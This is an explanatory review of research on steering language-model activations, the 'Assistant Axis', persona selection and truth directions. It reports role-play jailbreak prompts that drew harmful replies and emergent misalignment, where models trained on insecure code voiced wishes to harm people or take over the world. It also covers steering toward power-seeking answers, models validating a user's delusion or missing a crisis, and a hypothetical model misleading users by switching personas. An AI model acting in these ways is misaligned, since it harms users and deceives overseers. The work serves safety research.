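It is also unclear what "natural" means between two days. No question in the test has an answer halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the fitted curves fill that gap by assumption. If Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim are right that the weekdays behave like seven separate states, the curves may cross the gap more smoothly than the model ever does by itself. This is less of a problem for ages, because their 91 average points leave much smaller gaps.

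### Moving in one dimension without disturbing another

The method also extends from curves to surfaces, which matter more for off-target effects. Wurgaft and colleagues placed 25 words such as "film" and "rain" on a five-by-five grid and prompted the model with a long random walk between neighbouring words. The words have no such arrangement in ordinary text, so the model could learn the grid only from the prompt. Its activations formed a curved sheet with the words arranged as they were on the grid. Steering along the sheet could move the predicted position along either axis of the grid with little movement along the other. Steering in a straight line made the predicted position jump between the endpoints.

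They found a similar arrangement for weekdays in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. The model spreads its probability more widely across the days when adding 16 to 20 days than when adding 1 to 5, and the circles for different ranges of numbers stack into a rough cylinder. Steering around the three circles for smaller numbers kept the days in order, and the probability was more spread out on the circles for larger numbers. In principle, steering could therefore control how spread out the probability is separately from which day is most likely. Similar control over open-ended writing would help make assistants' answers more varied, but this experiment only covered the next token.

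### Measuring a step by what it does to the output

Fitting a curve is one way to avoid harmful steps, but a more general way is to measure each step by how much it changes the output distribution. A step's ordinary length is a poor measure of its effect because the coordinates of the latent space are partly arbitrary. Multiplying one coordinate by 10 and making the next layer divide it by 10 would leave the model's outputs the same but change the distances between its activations.

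Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, uses a measure that doesn't depend on this choice. For a small step δ, the divergence between the old and new output distributions is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

G is a matrix called the Fisher metric. At the last layer, it is the covariance of the output vectors, with each vector weighted by its token's probability. At an earlier layer, G also depends on how the later layers transform the step.

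In the three-word model at the activation (2, 1), the metric is

G = [0.233, −0.188; −0.188, 0.195]

with a semicolon between the rows. Suppose the aim is to raise the score of "bad" relative to "good" by 0.2. The step (−0.1, 0) does this, with a predicted divergence of 0.0012. The step (−0.1, −0.096) does it too, and its predicted divergence is only 0.00026. The longer step disturbs the output about 4.5 times less, because it also lowers the score of "Paris", which would otherwise gain.

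The general rule for the least disturbing step is

δ = b · A⁻¹q / (qᵀA⁻¹q), with A = G + αI

where q is the direction that increases the target fastest by ordinary length, b is the change requested, and α is a small number that makes the calculation stable. The method that Park and colleagues used to move Gemma from "maintain" to "maintains" takes steps of this kind at the last layer. They also found that straight steering does little harm when almost all the probability is already on pairs such as "father" and "mother", because little of it then leaks to words such as "friend".

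Their analysis explains why the midpoint of the straight line between two contexts' last-layer activations is a bad compromise between the contexts. At that midpoint, each token's probability is proportional to √(p₀ · p₁), where p₀ and p₁ are its probabilities at the two ends. The numbers below are invented.

| Context | "Paris" | "Berlin" | "the" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About France | 79% | 1% | 20% |
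| About Germany | 1% | 79% | 20% |
| Straight midpoint | 24% | 24% | 53% |
| Average of the two distributions | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The straight midpoint favours words that both contexts allow, and generic words such as "the" usually fit both. In an image model, the straight midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" favoured pictures of a black-and-white dog. The straight line may therefore suit someone who wants what the contexts have in common, but averaging the distributions is the better way to get a mixture of the two answers.

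### How much disturbance the metric avoids

Picozzi checked the formula for small steps on 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt, using 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000. In a separate test, Picozzi moved 216 prompts towards a target in many small steps, recalculating the direction after each. Steps chosen with the metric accumulated about 11 to 127 times less divergence than ordinary gradient steps with the same effect on the target.

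Recalculating the update for each prompt takes a lot of computation, so Picozzi also tried reusable updates. In all four models tested, an update learned from four prompts raised the desired preference, on average, on eight new prompts. It changed the model's behavior on a set of reference texts about 3 to 6 times less than an ordinary update did. This reduction is useful, but the much larger ones seem to require a new calculation for every prompt.

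Compared with gradient steps, the metric reduced off-target divergence in small instruction-tuned models by a factor of 8 to 74 when the goal was less flattery, and by 4 to 550 when it was a different writing style. These figures don't measure the method's advantage over an averaged steering vector. They also measure probabilities, so a reader could still find the edited answers as flattering as before, or worse written. The formula becomes less accurate as the pushes get larger, with the ratio of measured to predicted advantage falling from 0.92 to 0.86 to 0.76 across three strengths.

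### What different models share

Picozzi also used outputs to compare ten models of different designs, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, Picozzi measured the distance between the next-token distributions for every pair of 200 sentence openings, then compared the rankings of those distances across models. The average rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.62 when the distances were measured between middle-layer activations.

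Some of this agreement is expected, because models that predict the same text well must give similar predictions, though they need not use the same internal coordinates. The agreement is still useful for control. A steering vector from one model has no obvious meaning in another's coordinates, but a prompt's distances to a fixed set of other prompts can be compared across models. A topic classifier that used these distances was right 66% of the time on a different model, compared with 72% on its own model and 12.5% by chance.

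Picozzi tested where this geometry comes from by training small networks of three designs on eight pairs of artificial languages. The languages in each pair used every token equally often and were equally predictable, but had different rules for which tokens follow which. Switching to the other language reproduced over 99% of the expected difference in geometry, while switching to another design changed almost nothing. This kind of causal evidence was missing for months and facts in large models. But the languages were tiny, with 64 contexts and 64 possible next tokens, and the result concerns the geometry of outputs, so it doesn't settle how text shapes activations.

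### Curves without a calendar

Constructing the weekday curve requires knowing which day each question leads to and that the days repeat. Two methods are designed to work without this knowledge.

Oozeer and colleagues train a small network to place activations so that the distances between them match the distances between the model's output distributions, then look for the shortest path. The method needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven days, but no label for each question. It departed from natural output 12 times less than the better of the two older methods on weekdays, and 2.4 times less on months. On letters and ages, it departed more than either.

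The new method also gave the target age a much higher probability at the end of a path between ages, 79% compared with 14% for the older methods. The path visited only 14% of the ages it should have passed through, though, while the labelled curve visited 95%. The new method would therefore work well for jumping from one age to another but badly for moving gradually between them. This comparison was also uneven, in the opposite direction from the earlier one, because the new method replaced the whole activation and the older ones replaced 64 components. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge this and propose letting all the methods replace the whole activation as a next step.

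*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) targets behaviours that have no order, such as seeking power. It adds products of coordinates, such as x², xy and y², to each activation and calculates an ordinary steering vector in the enlarged space. A straight line there corresponds to a curve in the original space, so the push can vary in direction and size between activations.

They first estimated how curved the activations for each concept are by dividing the distance between two points along the surface by the straight-line distance between them. This ratio is 1 on a flat surface and 1.38 for Monday and Thursday on the circle of weekdays. They found many pairs with ratios well above 1. However, they measured both distances through a trained network that compresses the activations and can stretch a flat surface, so the high ratios may come from either real curvature or this stretching.

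On multiple-choice questions about four behaviours, curved steering beat straight steering in seven of eight comparisons. With Llama-3.2-1B, curved steering raised the probability of the power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. The results were much less consistent when the models wrote freely. The table shows how much each method raised the trait's rating, which a language model scored out of 100.

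| Trait | Llama, straight | Llama, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

Curved steering won three of these comparisons, tied one and lost four. For rudeness, it was far worse on one model and far better on the other. The ratings measure only the strength of the trait, so curved steering may have reduced fluency even where it won. Raval and colleagues suggest that free text contains many other kinds of information that affect the shape of the activations.

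### What a curve for honesty would need

Weekdays are unusually convenient to study because they have a fixed order and each is a single word, so the next-token distribution directly shows the model's position among the seven days. Honesty has no such order and no comparable list of tokens. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that refusal, flattery and whole passages of text remain untested, and that such concepts may need several shapes at once or something other than a surface.

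People also disagree about what counts as "well written". Researchers could ask raters to score a thousand essays from 1 to 10, then fit a curve through the average activation for each score. But a plain report and an ornate story might both score 8, and the average of their activations could be as meaningless as the centre of the weekday circle. Formality looks more promising because its levels have a recognisable order, and researchers could collect versions of the same message at many levels, changing the formality but not the content.

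Staying on a curve of natural activations preserves fluency, but it also limits what steering can achieve, because it avoids unfamiliar activations, some of which might be useful. In these experiments, "natural" means close to what the model produces without steering, including its usual mistakes and clichés. Staying that close may therefore rule out the eloquent mathematics that Turner and colleagues hoped vector addition might reach.

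Even for ordinary steering vectors, success on short answers doesn't reliably predict success in free text. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested the same vectors on choices between A and B and on free text. The flattery vector also worked in free text, where the average score was 1.35 with a negative push, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with a positive push. Pushing in either direction lowered the score for refusal and raised it for hallucination. In 12 of 288 sets of answers, at least one reply still hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens, a problem the A/B test can't detect.

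A test of curved steering on formality would therefore need whole replies. The straight and curved methods should edit the same part of the activation and aim for several intermediate levels of formality, and people should rate the replies for formality, fluency and accuracy. If the curved method produced better intermediate levels without making the text worse, that would be the first strong reason to use it for anything besides calendars and counting.

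## The Assistant among the characters learned from web text

People who use a chat assistant care about its whole character, not just a single trait such as formality. They expect it to stay helpful and level-headed throughout a conversation. A base model has no such character of its own, since it will continue text by a chemist as readily as text by a cartoon villain. An assistant's predictability therefore depends on where post-training puts it among these characters and how firmly it stays there.

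### One character selected from many

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named an idea researchers had discussed for years. To predict web text well, a model has to learn to imitate the people and characters in it, because the next line of a story depends on what its characters know and want. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. When a user asks a question, the model responds with its prediction of what the Assistant would say.

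If the Assistant is a character learned from web text, people can predict how it will act in a new situation by asking what such a character would do. Some of the evidence for this view comes from models talking as if they were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. It is hard to see why post-training would reward such remarks, but a character assembled mostly from human ones might well make them.

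Other mistakes look less human. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that it does, then answered "No". Marks and colleagues compare this to an actor who has received contradictory stage directions. That may be true, but almost any strange output could be explained in a similar way, which makes the theory harder to refute.

### Turning 275 characters into vectors

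Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant's place in the latent space. They listed 275 roles, including an editor, a jester, an oracle and a ghost, and wrote five instructions for playing each one. Under each instruction, they asked three open models 240 questions, such as how they viewed people who take credit for others' work, which produced 1,200 replies per role from each model.

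Another language model judged whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over all tokens in the fully played replies, and separately over all tokens in the partly played ones. They kept an average only if it came from at least ten replies. They then used principal component analysis to find the main directions along which these role vectors differed.

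| Model | Role vectors | Directions that cover 70% of the variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 |

The first direction ordered the roles similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Bards, tricksters and ghosts were near one end, and analysts, reviewers and consultants were near the other. The researchers also recorded the Assistant's default replies, with no role assigned. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, these replies were only 0.03 from the end of the first direction, but 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end of the next nine. The Assistant is therefore extreme on the first direction and fairly average on the other nine.

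Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as a difference of averages, like an ordinary steering vector:

v = average of default replies − average of fully played roles

An activation's position on the axis is its dot product with v scaled to length 1. The axis points in roughly the same direction as the first principal component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. Together, all the character directions accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat replies. Most of the rest probably reflects topic and grammar.

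### Pushing along the axis

If the axis measures how much the model is acting as the Assistant, pushing the model along it should change which character replies. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked for its name. Without steering, it answered as Qwen. When they pushed it away from the Assistant, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When they pushed harder, it answered as C-17, a character who claimed to pray to the god of the code.

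Of the other models, Gemma mostly gave itself nonhuman names, while Llama was as likely to take on a human character as a nonhuman one. When steered strongly, both wrote in a mystical, theatrical style. Hewitt had to train a direction to make its effect depend on its strength, but here an ordinary difference of averages behaved similarly.

Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful replies to prompts that assign a role in order to get around a model's safeguards. Without steering, 1,100 of these prompts produced harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. So some roles can greatly affect a model's behavior, even though expert roles barely affect its accuracy. With steering, the model in most cases still discussed the topic but offered a harmless alternative.

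The axis seems to exist before post-training creates the Assistant. Lu and colleagues extracted it from two post-trained models and added it to the matching base models. When completing phrases such as "My job is to", the base models then described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as people with a religious purpose. Post-training presumably added the idea of being an AI to this helpful professional. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that directions for single traits, extracted from an early stage of pretraining, still steered the finished assistant.

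The first direction in Gemma's base model had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the one in the post-trained model, but some of this agreement may come from the text itself, because Lu and colleagues fed both models the same replies, all written by the post-trained one. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first direction did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest, so they recommend using the difference of averages for other models.

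### Conversations that move the model

To see whether ordinary conversations move a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems, and the nature of AI. Each target model talked to three different simulated users.

All three models stayed close to the Assistant in coding conversations but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones, even though nobody was trying to defeat their safeguards. They were mostly stable in writing conversations, though Gemma moved somewhat when the user wanted a particular creative voice.

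The model's drift depended more on the user's latest message than on a slow build-up over the conversation. The message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position in the next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. A conversation about the user's feelings may therefore keep a model away from the Assistant mainly because each new message is emotional. Messages that pressed the model to describe its inner experience had the same effect, while practical requests, such as one for a checklist, kept it near the Assistant.

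Practical requests could also return the model to the Assistant character. In one test, Qwen accepted a harmful role and answered a series of unethical questions. After several requests for ordinary explanations, it refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns.

Moving away from the Assistant isn't harmful in itself. To measure the risk, the researchers created 2,750 openings in which a model played some role, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between the model's position during the opening and its later rate of harmful replies was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explained about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies. Further away, the rate depended on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon was more harmful.

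Two longer simulated conversations illustrate the possible harm. In one, the user came to believe that they were discovering a new kind of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen told them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In the other, Llama approved of a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind and failed to recognise an emergency. In both, the model's position on the axis had fallen before the worst replies. Because the researchers picked these simulated conversations as examples, they don't show how often real users get such replies.

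### Keeping activations within a range

A constant push towards the Assistant would affect every reply, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues instead set a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis and τ is the minimum. Suppose τ is 3 and v is (1, 0), so the formula can change only the first coordinate. An activation of (2, 5) is one unit short, so the formula moves it to (3, 5). An activation of (4, 5) is already above the minimum, so it stays where it is.

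The researchers tried various minimums and groups of layers on Qwen and Llama. The best minimum was the 25th percentile of positions across 912,000 recorded replies, which they say is close to the Assistant's average position. If so, the method probably edits many ordinary replies as well. It worked best when applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the later part of each network.

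With these settings, the rate of harmful replies to the role prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. That is a good result for such a simple edit, but much of the problem remains. Prompts that work 65% to 88% of the time would still work 26% to 35% of the time after a 60% reduction. The researchers chose the settings using results from these tests, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

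Capping also improved the two conversations described above when the researchers replayed them with the same user messages. Qwen's replies about AI consciousness became more measured, and Llama's replies acknowledged the user's distress. A real user might have responded differently to more sensible replies, so the replays are only a rough guide to how the conversations would have gone.

None of the four tests covers creative writing, where a user may well want a bard or a trickster. Since these characters lie at the far end of the axis, a cap could make stories blander without lowering any scores. The models were also well below the frontier, and none used a reasoning mode, so it isn't known whether the same settings would help a leading assistant.

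### Other roles, other languages and longer sessions

The Assistant Axis depends on which characters the researchers chose, because it measures distance from their average. If one kind of character had dominated the list, the axis would mostly have measured how much the model differed from that kind. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) shows the effect of using a different list, made up of social roles arranged in five levels from small-scale to large-scale. The first direction followed that scale and accounted for 53% of the variation in a Qwen model and 42% in a Llama model. The default assistant was not at either extreme of this direction, falling near the third level in Qwen and the fourth in Llama.

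This doesn't refute the Assistant Axis, since a space can contain both directions. But "the main axis of character" means the main axis among the characters someone chose to include. *Many Are My Names* (2026) is suitably cautious in using a similar axis only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction for the Assistant.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed an axis for each of about 30 languages. Excluding Chinese, the average cosine similarity between two languages' axes was 0.785, an angle of about 38 degrees. The Chinese axis had an average similarity of 0.509 with the others, or about 59 degrees. One suggested explanation is that Qwen3 models avoid politically sensitive questions in Chinese or answer them falsely, so the Chinese Assistant may be a partly different character. A warning threshold set on English conversations might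 therefore work badly in Chinese.

The finding that coding keeps a model in character has had a mixed reception. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long work sessions with coding assistants, mostly on software. They copied the context at various points and used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model would typically say in a new chat that it had no preferences, but after hours of coding it might choose Python.

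The main comparison used one very long session and 23 models. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of the models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after meaningless filler of the same length. The drop often appeared early and persisted without growing as the session continued. A short reminder of how the assistant should behave reversed it, but control experiments suggested that other interruptions might work too.

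The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because Lu and colleagues measured activations while the conversation was still about code, whereas Ding and colleagues measured the tone of answers to personal questions afterwards. Naming a favourite language is also very different from encouraging a delusion. But the filler condition included the same personal questions, so the earlier conversation must have had some effect, and 15 turns of chat may be too few to reveal it.

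Developers can use the axis as an early warning, checking a conversation more closely when the model's position is low. But a low position doesn't show whether the model is playing an angel or a demon. To tell them apart, a developer would need to measure other directions in the latent space or read the replies.

### When training moves the character

Training can change an assistant's character more lastingly than a conversation can. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. According to Marks and colleagues, the models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on wrong answers to medical questions can have a similar effect. In a less harmful case, a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer as if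 it were the 19th century, giving the number of US states as 38.

The persona selection model explains this by asking what sort of character would give the answers in the training data. The reasoning is the same as in the Bayesian account of prompts, except that the evidence comes from training. Suppose a competent, well-meaning programmer would insert a security hole without being asked 1% of the time, a careless one 10% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. The table shows how the probabilities of the three characters change. (All the numbers are invented.)

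| Character | At the start | After one example | After two examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent and well-meaning | 90% | 39% | 3% |
| Careless | 9% | 39% | 26% |
| Malicious | 1% | 22% | 72% |

If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps as a teaching example, all three characters would be about equally likely to write it, so the probabilities would hardly change. Consistent with this, when researchers kept the insecure code but changed the prompts to request it, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Developers now use this technique, called inoculation prompting, to limit unwanted side effects of training.

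The explanation would be more convincing if it had come before the result. Careless people probably wrote most of the insecure code on the web. If careless programmers in the example also left security holes 50% of the time, two examples would make the careless character 90% likely and the malicious one only 10% likely. If the trained models had merely become sloppy, the theory could have explained that too. Still, the training examples contained security holes that nobody had asked for, which looks less innocent than ordinary bad code, and even 10% is ten times the malicious character's initial probability. But anyone using the theory to predict the effect of a new dataset would have to estimate these probabilities before training.

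Measurements inside the models support this explanation. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned in this way and found several features that were more active than before. Strengthening the most important one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, increased the misbehaviour, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. The bad training data had apparently strengthened a type of character that the model had already learned from web text.

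In the same year, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic contrasted replies written under opposite instructions to find directions for traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. They called these directions persona vectors. Both prompts and training data moved models along them, and adding a vector during generation could bring out its trait. A developer could therefore measure a model's position before and after training and notice a change that the usual tests miss. This works only for traits someone has thought to measure, and web text contains many more kinds of character, both truthful and untruthful.

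Good character should spread in the same way. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Tice and colleagues changed how often the pretraining text described AIs behaving well or badly. More descriptions of good behaviour led to a better-behaved assistant after post-training, and more of bad behaviour led to a worse one. Marks and colleagues therefore suggest writing stories about admirable AIs for the training text. They think this matters most for traits that fiction rarely shows, such as comfort with being switched off.

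The direction of such an effect is easier to predict than how widely it will spread. In the inoculation experiments, training on the same insecure code either changed the model's general behavior or had little effect on it, depending on whether the prompts had asked for insecure code. A developer who trains a model on a narrow set of examples therefore still has to test it on unrelated tasks.

Teaching a character earlier doesn't remove the need for post-training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), models learned about the desired persona from the start of pretraining. On a multiple-choice test of the intended values, such a model scored 52.1% at the end of pretraining, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the advantage appeared only after post-training. This fits the view that pretraining supplies the characters and post-training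 selects among them.

### How much the Assistant explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is. At one extreme, the model is like a neutral simulator, and every goal in its output belongs to some character. At the other, the model has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose a model has learned to imitate Alice, who knows the news up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training rewards it for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The user would be misled even though neither character lied, and a study of Alice's honesty would not reveal the problem.

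An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. They wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide the Assistant's task, a harmless one for heads or a harmful one for tails, and stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model gave the two results about equal probability across 50 versions of the message. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into the model's other characters, but a model with preferences of its own would behave the same way.

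The evidence from inside models may also be biased. Marks and colleagues point out that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates. If so, researchers would mostly find features that support the theory. *Whether, Not Which* (2026), for example, reports that probes detect emotion as accurately in base models as in post-trained ones, and presents this as support for the theory. But this result shows only that the information was there before post-training, not that the Assistant's behaviour depends on it.

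It is also unclear how well defined the Assistant is. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses an argument by the writer nostalgebraist that developers asked models to play a character they had barely described, and that the models had to fill the gaps from the text they were trained on. If so, there may be no definite answer to what the Assistant would do in situations that training never covered. Marks and colleagues end *The Persona Selection Model* with a list of open questions, including what exactly a persona is.

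A sharper test would be to use the base model to predict how the finished assistant will behave, record the predictions before post-training, and then count how many came true. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) observes that if post-training only selects and refines a character, studying the base model should explain much of what the assistant does.

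The theory may fit less well as reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches to a task and training strengthens the successful ones, makes up more of post-training. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay that accepts the theory for current models, argues that reinforcement learning will eventually take a model beyond every character in its training text. Web text contains no real examples of a kind superintelligence, so the model would have to extrapolate, and the result might not be what a good person would grow into. A reply to the essay objects that training changes a model gradually, so its existing motives would mostly persist.

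Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but by the end of the year Marks and colleagues had not found the theory less useful. This is their impression, not a measurement, and they think the theory could become much less useful as training grows further.

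## Directions for truth and what they do for accuracy

An assistant can stay in character and still repeat a popular myth or invent someone's birthplace. If a direction in a model's activations separates true statements from false ones, a developer could push the activations towards the true side, which might make the model's answers more accurate. Two groups tried this in 2023 on Meta's early Llama models and got encouraging results. Later experiments suggest that such directions are more useful for detecting errors than for correcting them.

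### True and false sentences

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave LLaMA-2 models thousands of simple statements about facts such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means, and recorded the activation at the full stop. In the 13 and 70 billion parameter versions, the activations for true and false statements on a topic formed two visibly separate groups. The line from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones is a candidate truth direction.

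They then checked whether the model uses this direction. The prompt contained two statements about Spanish words, with the labels TRUE and FALSE, and ended with a new statement for the model to label. They took a vector from statements about cities, added it to the activations of false Spanish statements, and calculated

effect = (score with the vector − score without it) / (score of true statements − score of false ones)

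where the score is the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Suppose true statements normally score 0.6 and false ones −0.6. A push that lifts the false ones to 0.42 has an effect of 1.02 / 1.2, or 0.85. The 13B model did show an effect of 0.85, and subtracting the vector from true statements had an effect of 0.97. A vector from logistic regression on the same city statements classified the Spanish ones about as well, but its effects were only 0.33 and 0.52.

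This experiment changes how the model labels a statement already in the prompt, but it doesn't show that the model will write truer statements of its own.

### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023; not the KoCo group) tested whole answers. Their method edits attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention step in each layer. They ran LLaMA-7B on 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA and trained a probe on each head's output. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best one distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy.

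The method changes only the heads with the most accurate probes:

head output ← head output + α · σ · θ

Here θ is the unit vector pointing from the average false answer to the average true one, σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along θ, and α is the strength. Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and a strength of 15 after a search on a small part of the data. The table shows the results for Alpaca and Vicuna, two assistants built on LLaMA-7B. The last column multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment".

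| Model | True | True × informative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% |

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the share of informative answers, which fell from about 93% to 84% for Vicuna. Li and colleagues found that stronger pushes brought more replies of "I have no comment". Vicuna also became less fluent, with its prediction loss on ordinary web text rising from 2.63 to 3.36, which roughly doubles its perplexity.

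The gain was also much smaller when the models only had to rank the truthful answer above the false ones. Alpaca's accuracy on that version of the test rose from 27.8% to 31.9%. Some of the improvement in written answers may therefore come from more cautious replies that avoid repeating a myth but don't give the right fact either.

As in AxBench, prompting outperformed the intervention alone. On the original LLaMA-7B, a prompt with solved examples scored 49.5% for true and informative answers, compared with 43.5% for the intervention and 51.4% for both together. The same vectors modestly raised accuracy on three other tests, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. In all three, the model chose among given answers, so these gains don't show that it could recall more facts.

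### Why web text might contain the direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way a model could learn to separate truth from falsehood even though web pages don't come with truth labels. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, tracking whether the text so far is accurate helps to predict what comes next. The paper's one-layer model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false along a line.

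Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group writers by reliability. No writer is right about everything, but the BBC and the *New York Times* share many beliefs and a similar style. A model that has learned this grouping can infer, without a source label, that a passage comes from a reliable writer. It can then continue the passage accurately, even on a topic it has never seen that writer discuss.

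The researchers tested this by training small models on artificial arithmetic. Each operator had a correct and an incorrect meaning. For example, the same symbol between 3 and 2 might give 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction). In one dataset, some writers were reliable on every operator and others on none. In the other, each writer was reliable on a different set of operators, so there was no generally truthful group. The researchers then asked the model for a writer's answer on an operator that the writer had never used in training. When the data included a truthful group, the model gave mostly correct answers for a reliable writer. Without such a group, it gave mostly incorrect answers for the most reliable of these writers, apparently because the most similar writer in the data was wrong about that operator.

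This is causal evidence, but every artificial writer was labeled with a name, and a model trained on web text usually has to infer who is writing. The evidence from a real model is harder to interpret. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on unrelated ones. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to people. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia didn't help. But "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so Alpaca may partly have learned to contradict the question. On a separate set of misconceptions, the rise from 54% to 59% was well within the margin of error.

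### True, likely or merely familiar

A probe that separates true sentences from false ones may be detecting another property that usually accompanies truth. The table shows how three such properties can differ from truth.

| Sentence | True | Likely wording | Familiar subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The city of Paris is in France. | yes | yes | yes |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | no | yes | yes |
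| A correct sentence about an obscure player's birthplace | yes | no | no |

A false sentence can be probable text. LLaMA-2-70B, for example, gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark used such cases to test whether their truth direction was only tracking probable text. They trained a probe on nonfactual passages that ended in either a very likely token or an unlikely one, then used it to classify statements as true or false. The probe did well on Spanish translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but worse than chance on some statements where the two conflict. The models therefore represent more than how probable a sentence is.

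However, a vector from the same nonfactual passages changed the 13B model's labels on the Spanish statements surprisingly well, with effects of 0.70 and 0.54. Changing a model's labels with a vector is therefore weak evidence that the vector represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also used only uncontroversial statements, so they couldn't separate what is true from what most people believe, a difference that matters most when someone asks about a subject most people get wrong.

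In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for how Gemma 2 models represent familiarity with a name. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found one feature that was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. For example, the first is active on the film title "12 Angry Men" and the second on the invented title "20 Angry Men".

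Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2B chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model had correctly declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but with the stronger feature it invented an answer.

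Ferrando and colleagues traced part of the mechanism. Some attention heads carry facts from a name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. The unknown-name feature makes these heads attend less to the name, and the known-name feature makes them attend more. Attending to a name is useful only if the model has learned something about it. The steering was very strong, with pushes about twice as long as the activations. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

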